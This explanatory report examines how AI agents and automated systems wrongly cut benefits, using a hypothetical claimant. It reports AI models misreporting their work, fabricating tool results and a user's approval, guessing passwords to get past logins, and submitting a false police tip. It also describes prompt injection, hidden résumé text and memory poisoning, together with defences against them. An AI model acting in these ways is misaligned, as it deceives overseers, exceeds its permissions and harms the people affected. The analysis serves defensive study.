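Newer models still skip tools. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on 750 tasks in fields such as finance, medicine and law. Each task required a tool for a correct answer. The table shows results for four of the newer models.

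| Model | Used the tool correctly | Made no valid tool call | Ignored the result | Added invented data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 86.3% | 11.8% | 1.7% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 15.6% | 4.4% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 79.1% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 75.8% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 2.4% |

The last column counts only agents that called the tool and then added something to its result, so its low figures next to Gurram's 42.5% don't show that fabrication has nearly disappeared. Agents that answered without calling the tool are in the third column, along with any that declined to answer. Soni's tasks also encouraged agents to skip the tool, because a model could have a plausible answer in memory. No model has Teresa Lund's July wages in memory, so an agent may be more likely to look them up, but if it didn't, it could only guess.

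The evidence on the most capable models comes mainly from their developer. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, notes that earlier Claude models often wrote out fake tool calls and fake results as if they had queried a database. When the tool it needed was missing, Mythos Preview behaved properly in 84.8% of tests, compared with 61.8% for the best earlier model.

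Anthropic also looked for training runs in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks that both models did, it found this in 0.18% of runs for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Opus 4.6. The detector flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. A benefits agent with the lower rate would misreport its work in 180 of every 100,000 cases. But training tasks differ a lot from benefit claims, so the real figure could be much higher or lower.

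### When a false result becomes a record

In step 5 the agent wrote "abroad since March" in Lund's case notes, where later programs will treat it as a recorded fact. A debt agent might use it to calculate that she owes five months of benefit, or 3,000. A fraud-scoring program might then count the debt against her. Three systems would then indicate that Lund has broken the rules, all based on one search.

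*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how such errors generally spread when agents take each other's output as a premise, and when they store unverified claims and reuse them. Correcting the original mistake does not correct the copies. If the agency later removes the other woman's journey from Lund's file, the debt remains until somebody traces it back to the same search. Provenance, a record of which query and source each stated fact came from, would make it possible to trace the error.

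Agents can also put invented statements into another organisation's files. In July 2026, one sent police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among several things its models should not have done. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up and carry out example tasks on random web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

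Anthropic's instructions prohibited logins, purchases and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. Philadelphia police said that the tip went to spam and that nobody passed it on for investigation. An agency's case system may have no spam filter for entries from the agency's own software.

### How errors pass between agents

Some developers use several agents, hoping that later ones will correct earlier ones. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues tested this in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) by passing texts on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire, along chains of two or three models. They scored each text from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, so the text became better supported. But its factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, partly because later models deleted true statements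 or wrongly "corrected" them.

The researchers also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected a false claim in 35.2% of the transitions, passed it on unchanged in 21.3% and made it worse in 7.3%. In most of the rest, it weakened or deleted the claim.

A good deal of the improvement came from the order of the models. Judging from the published averages, GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment, and LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest score, always went last in the three-model chains. In separate chains that ended with GPT-5.3, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.418 when the same model went first. Reading earlier drafts therefore seems to have lowered its score by 0.08 or 0.09, a little over half of the fall in the main experiment.

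Agents in a benefits office may not manage even that much correction. All three models had learned about photosynthesis in training, so a later one could spot an earlier one's mistake without looking anything up, but their training didn't cover where Teresa Lund was in March. A second agent can correct the first only by running its own query, and if it searches by the same name and date of birth, it may pick the same wrong woman.

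Groups of agents can also settle on a false claim. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) defines this formally. It tracks how likely each agent is to adopt one false statement and combines these probabilities into a measure of how far the statement has spread. If the measure stays above a set threshold for several consecutive rounds, the group has reached a false consensus. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) adds that the result depends on which agents communicate with each other, since an agent with many connections can spread either a false claim or a true one widely.

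*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives two reasons why agreement between agents can be weak evidence. Agents that run on the same underlying model tend to make the same mistakes, and agents that see each other's answers tend to move towards the majority. If three agents are each wrong about Lund's residence 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in one case in 1,000. If they share a model and read the same misleading note, all three could be wrong in as many as one case in ten.

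### Finding the step that caused the error

After a wrong decision, somebody has to work out where the run went wrong. In *AgentHallu*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could do this. They collected 693 runs from seven types of agent, 443 of which had ended in a plausible but false answer. People then marked the responsible step, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have led to the right answer. In Lund's run that is step 3, even though the harm occurred at step 5.

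Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 13 models, found the responsible step in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. Tool-use mistakes were much harder to locate, possibly because a missing query leaves no trace in the log. Five commercial models averaged only 11.6% on them, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 19.4%. GPT-5's accuracy fell with run length, from 40.3% on runs of up to five steps to 23.9% on runs of eleven or more.

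These were leading models in 2025, and newer ones may do better. The test was also harder than everyday work, because Liu and colleagues left out the runs on which four language models all agreed. Even the annotators, graduate students who knew the correct answers, initially agreed on the responsible step only 77.9% of the time. A caseworker reviewing Lund's file will not start with the correct answer.

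### How small error rates add up

A real claim can take far more than six steps, and errors add up across them as they do across the summaries in a file. The difference is that an agent can repair some errors on the way. Let p be the chance that a step introduces an error, n the number of steps, and r the share of errors that the agent or somebody else repairs before the end. Each step then leaves a lasting error with probability p(1 − r), and the chance that at least one error survives is

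1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error in 0.5% of its steps, takes 40 steps per claim and repairs none of its errors, 18% of claims will end up with at least one error. If it repairs 80% of its errors, the figure falls to 4%. Across 10,000 claims, about 1,800 files would contain an error in the first case and about 390 in the second. Some of those errors will not affect the decision.

Gurram's results suggest that a recovery rate of 80% is too high for the agents in that experiment. Where the calls ran cleanly, the agent failed 186 of the 277 tasks it had otherwise solved, so agents recovered from at most about a third of the wrong arguments. If r is one third, an error would survive in about 13% of 40-step claims.

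The formula depends only on the product p(1 − r), so repairing half of all errors has the same effect as making half as many. Without repair, an agency that wanted errors in no more than 1% of its 40-step claims would need an agent that made an error only about once in 4,000 steps.

Like the calculation for summaries, this one assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. In fact, they tend to cluster in difficult files. Suppose a tenth of the claims are difficult and have a 5% chance of error at each step, while the rest have none. The average is still 0.5% per step, but an error will occur in 9% of all claims instead of 18%, and in 87% of the difficult ones.

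One error can also lead to others in the same run. Once the agent has wrongly noted that Lund has been abroad since March, it may read her unanswered phone calls as evidence of this. These later mistakes do not change the chance that a run contains at least one error, but they make the original error harder to repair because more of the file seems to support it. Repair is also less likely when the checker shares the agent's weaknesses. Two independent checkers that each catch 80% of errors will together miss 4%, while two copies of the same checker may miss the full 20%.

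### Why agents guess instead of stopping

An agent that cannot find Lund's return journey could leave the question open and pass the case to an official, but developers often train and instruct agents in ways that discourage this. Like the tests that Kalai and colleagues studied, training that rewards an agent only for completing a task encourages guessing.

Anthropic found that some of its training tasks presented Mythos 5.1 with a login screen but no password, and the model could earn a reward by guessing a common one, such as "admin123". Only a small fraction of the training tasks had this flaw. Anthropic then gave its models new tasks with a login screen and no password, and every model tried to obtain or guess login details in every run. In about 20% of runs, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the obstacle.

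The company reviewed its computer-use training tasks, found that about half rewarded such behaviour or made it possible, and withdrew those tasks until it could improve them. Nobody has shown that the behaviour extends to benefit claims, but a travel tool that requires a passport number the agent does not have is a similar obstacle.

The pressure can also produce false approvals. During internal work at Anthropic, Fable 5.1 needed computing power that it could free by deleting another job, which required the user's explicit consent. The model fabricated a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. Anthropic's monitoring found this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the model's responses. A benefits agency may similarly require an official's approval before an agent stops a payment. That protects Lund only if the official's approval goes directly to the payment system, and not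 through text that the agent can write. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), which summarises Anthropic's review of 886 working sessions with an earlier model, describes a more ordinary form of the problem, in which the model skipped checks that took almost no effort and presented guesses as facts.

Instructions matter too, but the evidence is mixed on whether demanding an answer more firmly leads to more errors. Sethi and colleagues found the highest rate of unsupported answers and false excuses, 24.7%, with the standard prompt from CrewAI, a popular toolkit for building agents. That prompt insisted most firmly on a final answer. With a neutral prompt, the rate was 10.2%. But the researchers tested CrewAI with a different procedure, and when they made their own prompt stricter about relying on the tool, the rate fell slightly, from 14.1% to 12.1%.

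Giving the model a way to report failure had a much clearer effect. When Sethi and colleagues required it to write either "OK" or "FAILED" before each answer, the number of unsupported answers and false excuses fell from 97 to 6 out of 688. Telling the model to check the tool's result, without giving it a way to report failure, reduced the total only to 45. So the model could usually recognise an unusable result, but often answered anyway unless the instructions gave it an alternative. None of the nine agent toolkits the researchers examined included instructions for the model to follow when a tool failed.

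Every tool in the experiment returned something unusable, so the experiment could not measure how often the extra line would make a model reject a good result. An agency would need to measure that before relying on the line, because each false "FAILED" creates work for an official.

In Lund's case, the agency could let the agent record "residence not established" as well as "condition met" and "condition broken", and send cases with that first result to an official. Her payment would have to continue in the meantime. Otherwise she would lose the same 600 as if the agent had guessed wrong.

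## False data planted on purpose

If an agent cannot tell whether Teresa Lund came home, it can record that it does not know. This does not help when someone has deliberately supplied a convincing false answer. Accidental errors often conflict with other records, such as those of a care home paying wages to a woman who is supposedly abroad, and a careful official can notice the conflict. A forger can choose whom to target and picks false details that match the other records.

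In the example for Lund's country, an agreeing date of birth added 14.26 points to the matching score. If an impostor has copied the date, it always agrees, so u, the chance that a stranger's record agrees, is 1 and the weight falls to log₂(0.98/1), or about −0.03. Agreement then doesn't help the agency tell Lund from somebody who has read her post.

### Identity theft

In the late 1980s William Woods and Matthew Keirans worked at the same hot dog cart in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Keirans then lived under Woods's name for three decades. When he stole a car, the authorities issued an arrest warrant for Woods. Between 2014 and 2022 Keirans used Woods's name to borrow more than $250,000 from two credit unions, according to *Former Hospital Administrator Sentenced to 12 Years in Federal Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Iowa.

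In August 2019 Woods, who was homeless, went to a bank in Los Angeles to report that someone had run up debts in his name. He had his genuine Social Security card and state identity card but could not answer the account's security questions. The manager phoned the number on the account, and Keirans answered the questions correctly. Keirans then faxed false documents to the police, who arrested Woods. Woods spent 428 days in jail and 147 in a mental hospital, and a court ordered doctors to give him psychotropic drugs. After he pleaded no contest in exchange for his release, the court told him to use only the name Matthew Keirans.

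The bank's checks were sensible, but they identified whoever controlled the account, and Keirans knew its details better than Woods did. The phone call was meant to confirm the facts another way, but the number came from the disputed account. In 2023 a detective used DNA to show that Woods was the son of a man in Kentucky whom Keirans had claimed as his own father. Keirans confessed, and a judge sentenced him to 12 years. An appeals court upheld the sentence in April 2026, in *United States of America v. Matthew David Keirans*, published by FindLaw.

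An agency that wants to confirm a fact with the person therefore needs contact details that predate the suspicious record or come from a source the suspect could not have changed. This takes time, and it works worst for people who, like Woods, have no fixed address.

Keirans did not use AI, but language models make some identity fraud easier. *California woman enrolled in college by scammers using AI to collect $9,000* (Lurye, 2025) describes criminals who enrol at colleges under stolen names and use chatbots to attend online classes until the student aid arrives. California colleges reported 1.2 million fraudulent applications in 2024, which led to 223,000 suspected fake enrolments. One college assigned homework to check that its students were real, and someone, probably using a chatbot, did it in the name of a man who had never signed up. Brittnee Nelson of Louisiana, who never went to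 college, discovered loans in her name when her credit score dropped, and it took two years to clear them.

In June 2025 the US Education Department responded by requiring about 125,000 first-time aid applicants to show government identity documents. Honest applicants have to take this extra step too, and it may not stop someone with forgeries as good as Keirans's.

Digital signatures would make forgery harder. The office that issues a record uses a secret key to compute a signature from the record's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If a forger changes one character of the record, the check fails. Issuing offices would have to protect their keys and replace old paper records, and agencies would need another process for people whose home countries do not sign documents. A signature also proves only who issued a record, so it does not help if the official who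 holds the key signs something false.

### Living people in the US death file

According to its inspector general (SSA OIG, 2025), the US Social Security Administration deliberately recorded 6,231 living immigrants as dead in April 2025 at the request of DHS, the department that runs SAVE. The immigrants had received Social Security numbers so they could work while on parole, a temporary permission to stay in the country. DHS said their parole had ended.

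On 7 April Kristi Noem, then head of DHS, asked the Social Security Administration to stop convicted criminals and suspected terrorists who were in the country illegally from using their Social Security numbers. Leland Dudek, the agency's acting commissioner, agreed that evening. In an email that the agency later released (Social Security Administration, 2025), he wrote that it had no suitable way to cancel a person's number. He therefore ordered staff to rename the Death Master File the "Ineligible Master File" and add to it the people on the list, whose "financial lives" would be "terminated".

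Jeremiah Schofield, then a senior official at the agency, described how this worked in a whistleblower disclosure, which two US senators attached to a letter (Blumenthal and Warren, 2026). Staff gave everyone on the list the same date of death, 8 March 2025. The agency's main register passed the deaths overnight to the death file, which banks, employers and other agencies use. Staff had already compared the names and birth dates with the Social Security numbers and found about 40 discrepancies. That check could catch a false match, but here it mainly helped staff record the false deaths against the intended people.

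Schofield said a death entry freezes a person's bank accounts and credit cards, stops any benefits and prevents legal work. The person must visit a Social Security office to reverse it. By 18 April, nearly three dozen people on the list had proved they were alive and regained their status, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead*. The agency removed the other death entries in early June. It is unclear how many people lost a job or access to their money in the meantime.

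The White House said that listing living immigrants as dead protected citizens' benefits and would encourage people to "self-deport" by removing a financial incentive to stay, according to KSL NewsRadio's *What we know about the Social Security Administration listing thousands of living* (2025). It also said that everyone on the list had links to terrorism or a criminal record, but gave no evidence. The list included a 13-year-old, and staff who checked some of the youngest people on it found no sign of crime, according to the Daily Herald's *Trump administration overrode Social Security staff to list immigrants as dead*, which carries reporting by The Washington Post.

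Even if DHS was right about everyone's immigration status, the agency could have recorded that status without falsely listing people as dead. On 23 June it began marking these records with an indicator showing that a person may have received a number properly but has no current immigration status. The indicator can also be wrong, but officials can check it against immigration records.

Schofield alleges that DHS sent a second list in late April, with 2.7 million people to mark as dead. A colleague checked a random sample of 25, and only two seemed to need further investigation of whether they were in the country illegally. The 95% confidence interval for the share who needed no such investigation runs from about 74% to 99%, which implies at least two million people on the list. Schofield also says that Jon Koval, who worked on the plan at DHS, expected people either to leave the country or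 to be detained when they came to prove that they were alive, which was the only way to correct the record.

As far as Schofield knew, the agency had not carried out the second request by the time he left in October 2025. Frank Bisignano, the current commissioner, told Congress in June 2026 that the agency had added no living people to the file since he arrived, according to FedScoop's *SSA hasn't marked living people as dead in database, commissioner says* (2026). His statement does not contradict the evidence about April 2025, when Dudek was in charge.

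The officials already knew the 6,231 people were alive, so asking them would have changed nothing. Limits on who can record a death are more useful against insiders. Two months earlier, staff had warned that anyone with the right permissions could record a death without proof, but the agency did not fix this. After Schofield's office refused to enter the deaths, somebody in the technology office did. Software that required a death certificate or equivalent evidence, plus approval from a second office, would have been harder to get around. It would also delay the recording of some real deaths, so the agency would pay more benefits to people who had died.

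### Instructions hidden in documents

A person with no access to an agency's database can still plant text in a document that the agency's software will read. In a prompt injection, the planted text is meant to make a language model treat it as an instruction. If Lund's landlord wanted her to move out, he could send the agency a letter containing a hidden instruction to record that she had moved abroad.

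Ordinary database software can keep commands and data apart. A programmer fixes the command in advance, and the software treats whatever a claimant types in the name field as a name. A language model receives the agency's instructions, the letter and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of tokens, and all of these tokens affect the probability of the next one. Developers can mark where the letter starts and train the model not to follow instructions in it, but this only makes the model less likely to follow them. The model also can't ignore every command in a file. "Stop taking ibuprofen" in a medical note is an instruction to the patient, and a good summary should include it.

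The largest recent measurement comes from a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to mislead agents built on 13 models (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). In most of the simulated tasks, an attempt succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and gave no sign of it in its final answer. In one task, the attacker had to get the agent to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary. An official who read only the agent's report would have missed such an attack.

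About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for a single turn because the attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. But an attacker can try repeatedly, and at 0.5% each, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Lund's landlord would struggle to send 200 letters unnoticed, but a fraud ring could spread its attempts across thousands of claims.

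These models are about a year old, and newer ones may resist attacks better. When the researchers replayed a collection of successful attacks, 16% worked against Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But across the 13 models, those with higher scores on a science test were not reliably more resistant, so an agency can't assume that the most capable model is the safest. Published results for added defences also need caution. Dziemian and colleagues note that newer attacks, adapted to the defence, have easily beaten some defences that were reported to have stopped every attack.

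### Hidden text in job applications

Some job applicants already try to influence screening software by hiding text in their résumés. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, examined 196,682 real résumés from the recruitment company hireEZ and flagged 2,030, or about 1%, for text that a human reader would not see. More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained extra skills or invented experience rather than commands to the software. Applicants were using the same trick on older keyword software by 2019.

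General-purpose detectors did badly on these résumés because they look for suspicious wording, and a list of skills is normal in a résumé. In a test with 100 manipulated résumés among 10,000, two detectors caught only 7% and 5% of the manipulated ones. A third caught 87%, but 0.9% of its flags were correct, so it must have flagged more than 9,000 applicants.

Zhang and colleagues did better by looking for text that software could extract but a person could not see on the page. Their cheaper method took 1.35 seconds and cost a hundredth of a cent per résumé, and about 86% of its flags were correct. At that rate, about 280 of the 2,030 flagged applicants had done nothing wrong. Some had used a template with decorative text or converted a file badly. Automatically rejecting flagged applicants would therefore create a new kind of false positive. The employer could instead give the model only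 the visible text and judge everyone on that.

The study counted attempts, so it doesn't show who lost a job. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how adding self-promotional text, with no new qualifications, affected applicants' rankings. The added text reliably helped when applicants were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. Occasionally a weaker applicant overtook a stronger one. These were controlled experiments, so the harm to honest applicants is plausible but much less well documented than what happened to Woods.

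### Limiting an agent after it reads untrusted text

Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep outside text away from the part that chooses its actions. For Lund, one model with no tools could read the letters and fill in a form with fields such as "date of return". Ordinary software would reject anything in that field that was not a date. A separate agent, with access to the payment system but not the letters, would then work from the form. The landlord's hidden command could not directly reach this second agent.

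The design reduces flexibility. If Lund writes that she came home by ferry and has kept the ticket, the form may have no place for this, so an official has to read the letter. The design also can't catch a false date, since a planted date looks the same as a real one. The résumé data suggest that this is a serious gap, because most applicants who hid text planted facts rather than commands.

To guard against planted facts, the agency could contact Lund at an address or phone number it held before the letter arrived. Giving claimants a month to reply before suspending a payment, as HMRC now does, would cost the agency up to one extra payment of 600 for each claimant who had really moved abroad. The month's notice would also protect Lund from a letter that no detector had flagged.

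### Poisoned memory and search indexes

The landlord's letter affects only Lund's case unless the agent saves something from it. Many agents have a memory, a store of notes from earlier work that they retrieve for similar requests. Others search an index of policy documents or past decisions. A false entry planted in either can influence cases long afterward.

In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested memory poisoning on an agent that answers questions about hospital records. All the staff shared the agent's memory, so an ordinary user could plant a note linking one patient to another patient's number. If a colleague later asked about the first patient, the agent might return the second patient's data, which could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug.

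When the memory held only the planted note, the attack worked 62% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers then added six genuine notes, two of them about the targeted patient, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 0%. With GPT-4o-mini, genuine notes often replaced the planted one among the three notes the agent retrieved. Llama still retrieved the planted note almost every time but did not act on it. The experiment used small, older models and one pair of patients, so the rates are weak evidence of what would happen in a modern hospital. But the results suggest that a new patient or first-time benefit claimant would have the least protection, because the memory would hold few genuine notes about them.

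Filtering the memory is difficult. Sunil and colleagues gave each note a trust score and found that a strict threshold could block every note, while a loose one missed subtle attacks. *MemPoison* (2026) tested many models and found that checks made when an agent saves a note are much weaker against less direct attacks, such as notes that have no effect until a particular situation arises. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving and retrieving notes more freely helps agents with long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities.

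An agency can avoid part of this conflict by keeping facts about people out of shared memory. The agent could still remember which database holds ferry records, but it would look up Lund's number and address in the identity register for every case. This requires a few extra queries and loses some useful notes about individual claimants. For a search index, the agency could admit only documents signed by the office responsible for them, though this would slow updates. Provenance records would also have to cover these notes and documents, so that staff who found a false one could reopen the decisions it had affected.

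## What a wrong decision does to a person, and why it is slow to undo

The false entry in Teresa Lund's file costs her 600 a month, whether it came from a clerk, a language model or her landlord. If her rent is 900, she has 550 left for everything else instead of 1,150. She can probably manage that for a few weeks. How much longer the loss lasts depends mostly on how the agency treats people it has flagged.

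### How one stopped payment becomes lasting harm

If the agency asks Lund about the travel record before it stops her benefit, she sends a payslip for July and keeps her money. If it stops the benefit and waits for her to object, she has to make the same argument while falling behind on her rent.

Stopping the payment first also shifts the burden of proof. The agency no longer has to show that Lund was abroad, because her payment stays stopped until she shows that she was not. Since the letter does not mention the travel record, she may assume the problem is her trip in June and send her ferry ticket, which does not explain another woman's departure in March.

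Robert Austin, a single father in El Paso, Texas, spent two years trying to get food stamps and other aid through a system like this. In late 2022 he and his daughter were living in his car. They were eligible, but the state turned them down and kept asking for the same forms, according to The Lever, a news site. Legal aid lawyers learned that the state's automated verification system had sent incorrect notices, wrongly denied claims and lost paperwork. Austin kept reapplying as he moved in and out of temporary housing, and eventually he lost the car too. The Lever presents his case as part of a wider problem with AI, but eligibility software without AI can lose forms just as easily.

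A wrong decision can also create new records that are accurate. If Lund misses her rent, her landlord may report the arrears to a credit bureau or take her to court. Even after the agency admits its mistake and pays her back, the credit bureau has no error to correct, because she did miss the rent. The next landlord who checks her history will still see the missed payment.

Her debt can grow in the meantime. If the agency demands back the 3,000 for the five months, it may add a penalty and interest, or deduct the money from her other benefits. If it does this before her appeal is decided, a slow appeal costs her more than a quick one, even if she wins.

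### When stopping a payment first is justified

Asking first costs money too, since some of the people the agency asks are not entitled to the payment. Let p be the chance that a flag is right. Let B be the benefit of stopping a wrong payment at once instead of asking first, and H the harm of stopping a right one. Acting first gains B with probability p and does harm H with probability 1 − p, so it is worthwhile only if

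pB − (1 − p)H > 0, which means p > H/(B + H).

In HMRC's first rollout of its child benefit checks, 38% of the flags were right. At p = 0.38, acting first makes sense only if H is less than about 0.61 times B (0.38/0.62). For the families in Northern Ireland, about 10% of the flags were right, so H would have had to be less than about 0.11 times B.

B is only the money the agency loses while it asks, not the full value of a fraudulent claim, because an agency that asks first will still stop the claim later. If asking takes a month, the agency can lose at most 600 on someone in Lund's position. If it usually recovers a third of such overpayments, B is 400.

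H includes what Lund loses while she is without the 600, but not the 600 itself if the agency pays it back. Suppose she pays a late fee of 50, loses 140 in wages while collecting documents, and has a 2% chance of losing her flat, which would cost her 8,000 and so adds 160. H is then 350, and the agency should act first only if more than 350/750, or 47%, of its flags are right. These amounts are invented, but they show that a small chance of a disaster can matter as much as the certain costs. H also includes the agency's own costs of answering complaints and restoring payments.

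If a claimant never opens the letter, she will lose her benefit even if the agency asks her before stopping it, only a month later. To protect her, the agency has to decide how to follow up when a claimant doesn't reply, for example by phoning her or checking with her employer.

H also depends on values. Many people think it is worse for a government to take money from an innocent person than to overpay a dishonest one by the same amount. Anyone who agrees should give H more weight, which raises the required p.

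Penalties are a much easier case than payments. An agency loses almost nothing by waiting for a reply before it imposes a fine, so B is close to zero and the required p is close to 1. Michigan nevertheless let a computer impose penalties when most of its findings were wrong.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to identify fraud and set penalties. MiDAS applied fixed rules and did not use a language model. About 50,000 fraud findings from this period affected about 40,000 people, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

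Many of the findings came from the same averaging that Robodebt used, which here spread a quarter's wages evenly over all its weeks, including those when the person claimed benefits. An electrician who earned $1,000 a week for six weeks, then lost his job and claimed benefits for the other seven weeks of the quarter, would appear to have hidden about $460 in wages in every week he claimed.

Robodebt turned such differences into debts. Michigan also called them fraud, which requires intent, and an average can't show intent. Claimants who later sued in federal court said the agency sent them a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they did not reply within ten days, the software treated them as having committed fraud.

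State law allowed a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the electrician had received $362 a week, the maximum benefit at the time, for seven weeks, the agency could demand the $2,534 back and add a penalty of $10,136. He would owe $12,670 even though he had done nothing wrong. The state could take the money from his wages and tax refunds.

Michigan began reviewing the cases after it stopped the automatic findings. The computer had been wrong in 93% of those it decided alone, Associated Press (2017) reported. With p at 7%, even suspending a payment first would have been justified only if H was less than 0.08 of B. Sander Levin, a member of Congress from Michigan, said running a fully automated system for so long had violated federal law, according to Michigan Public (2016).

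The agency then turned to about 28,000 cases in which staff had played some part. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of them and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. It gave these reasons.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals |
|---|---|
| Agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% |
| Claimant supplied new information when contacted | 15% |
| Information arrived after the decision and nobody had used it | 7.5% |
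| There was no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% |

Some of the claimants in the first row may have hidden earnings, but the agency had called them fraudsters without the evidence to know. Because the US Labor Department had disallowed averaging, the agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly wages, and many employers were slow to do so. The second row is more encouraging for anyone designing a safeguard, because about 1,000 findings were overturned once somebody managed to reach the claimant.

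The agency owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases and had paid out $722,093, or about $800 per refund if that covered all of them. In many of the other cases, it had never collected the penalty. The low total is therefore a poor measure of the harm, because a person can lose sleep or a job offer over a fraud debt of $12,670 without paying any of it. A refund also doesn't cover the interest on a loan taken out to pay the state.

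In 2015, claimants sued the state for seizing their money. The state argued that they had sued too late and could not claim damages, and the case went to the Michigan Supreme Court twice before the state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022. The state was still using the software after the lawsuit ended. In a letter to state auditors, Dale (2023), the agency's director, acknowledged the 93% error rate and said that the agency was working on a $78 million replacement with Deloitte, the consultancy that built the Texas system. According to *Government Use of AI*, a page by the American privacy group EPIC, the contract lets an independent auditor inspect the new system's source code.

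### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office pays parents a childcare allowance in advance and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. For more than a decade, it wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, treating minor paperwork errors as evidence, according to DutchNews (2024).

A statistical model scored applications for risk, and staff examined those with high scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that one of the model's indicators had been whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials also gave people with dual nationality extra scrutiny, and a minister admitted that institutional racism was a problem in the tax office, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefits affair recovery operation is ‘stuck’* (2022).

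A high score from the algorithm only brought a family to an official's attention. Officials then ruined families by applying a rule that made small faults very expensive, so NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) overstates the software's role when it blames the scandal on the algorithm. Suppose childcare costs a family €12,000 a year, the allowance covers €10,000 of it, and the parents can prove that they paid the nursery €11,700. A proportionate correction would take back five-sixths of the missing €300, or €250. The tax office instead demanded the whole €10,000. Until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law, and it later apologised to the victims.

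Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, lists the five criteria the government now uses to decide whether officials treated a parent with bias. The criteria describe things officials could do without a computer: stopping the allowance without assessing the individual case, demanding too many documents, running a "zero tolerance" investigation, failing to ask for a missing document, and cutting the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

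The office's collection methods made the debts worse. If it decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, it refused a personal payment plan, so the people with the largest alleged debts had the least time to pay. It also deducted what parents supposedly owed from their other benefits. In November 2026 a court in The Hague ruled in the case of a mother from whom the tax office had reclaimed money for 2007 and for 2011 to 2017, partly by cutting her help with rent, health insurance and the costs of raising children. The court said this had a snowball effect that left the family in serious financial need, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. It held the state liable to her children as well as to her, but stressed that the case was exceptional and has yet to decide what they should receive.

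### Why the Dutch are still paying compensation

When the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected a few thousand of them. By the end of 2025, 69,577 parents had applied and the government had recognised 43,753 as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The state has also cancelled about €1.06 billion of the families' debts to public bodies and paid €215.8 million of their arrears to private creditors. More than 115,000 children have received payments of up to €10,000 each. Help came too late for 541 parents who have died, and the ministry is dealing with their surviving relatives.

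Undoing the decisions has been slow partly because the ministry has to reconstruct what happened to each family in each year. Its quick first check turned away many real victims. The full assessment later recognised 14,805 of them, about a third of all recognised parents, according to *Beantwoording van de feitelijke vragen bij 22e Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), the ministry's written answers to parliament. Another 8,703 objections were still open at the end of 2025. Courts had set the ministry 17,937 deadlines, and it had missed 14,083 of them, or 79%. The operation had cost €6.9 billion by then, and the ministry expects a total of about €11.6 billion, or about €265,000 for each recognised parent, although the money also covers relatives and staff.

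Late decisions cost the ministry more than €59 million in penalties. Fines do not give an understaffed agency the people it needs to decide on time, and in June 2026 the highest administrative court concluded that the penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

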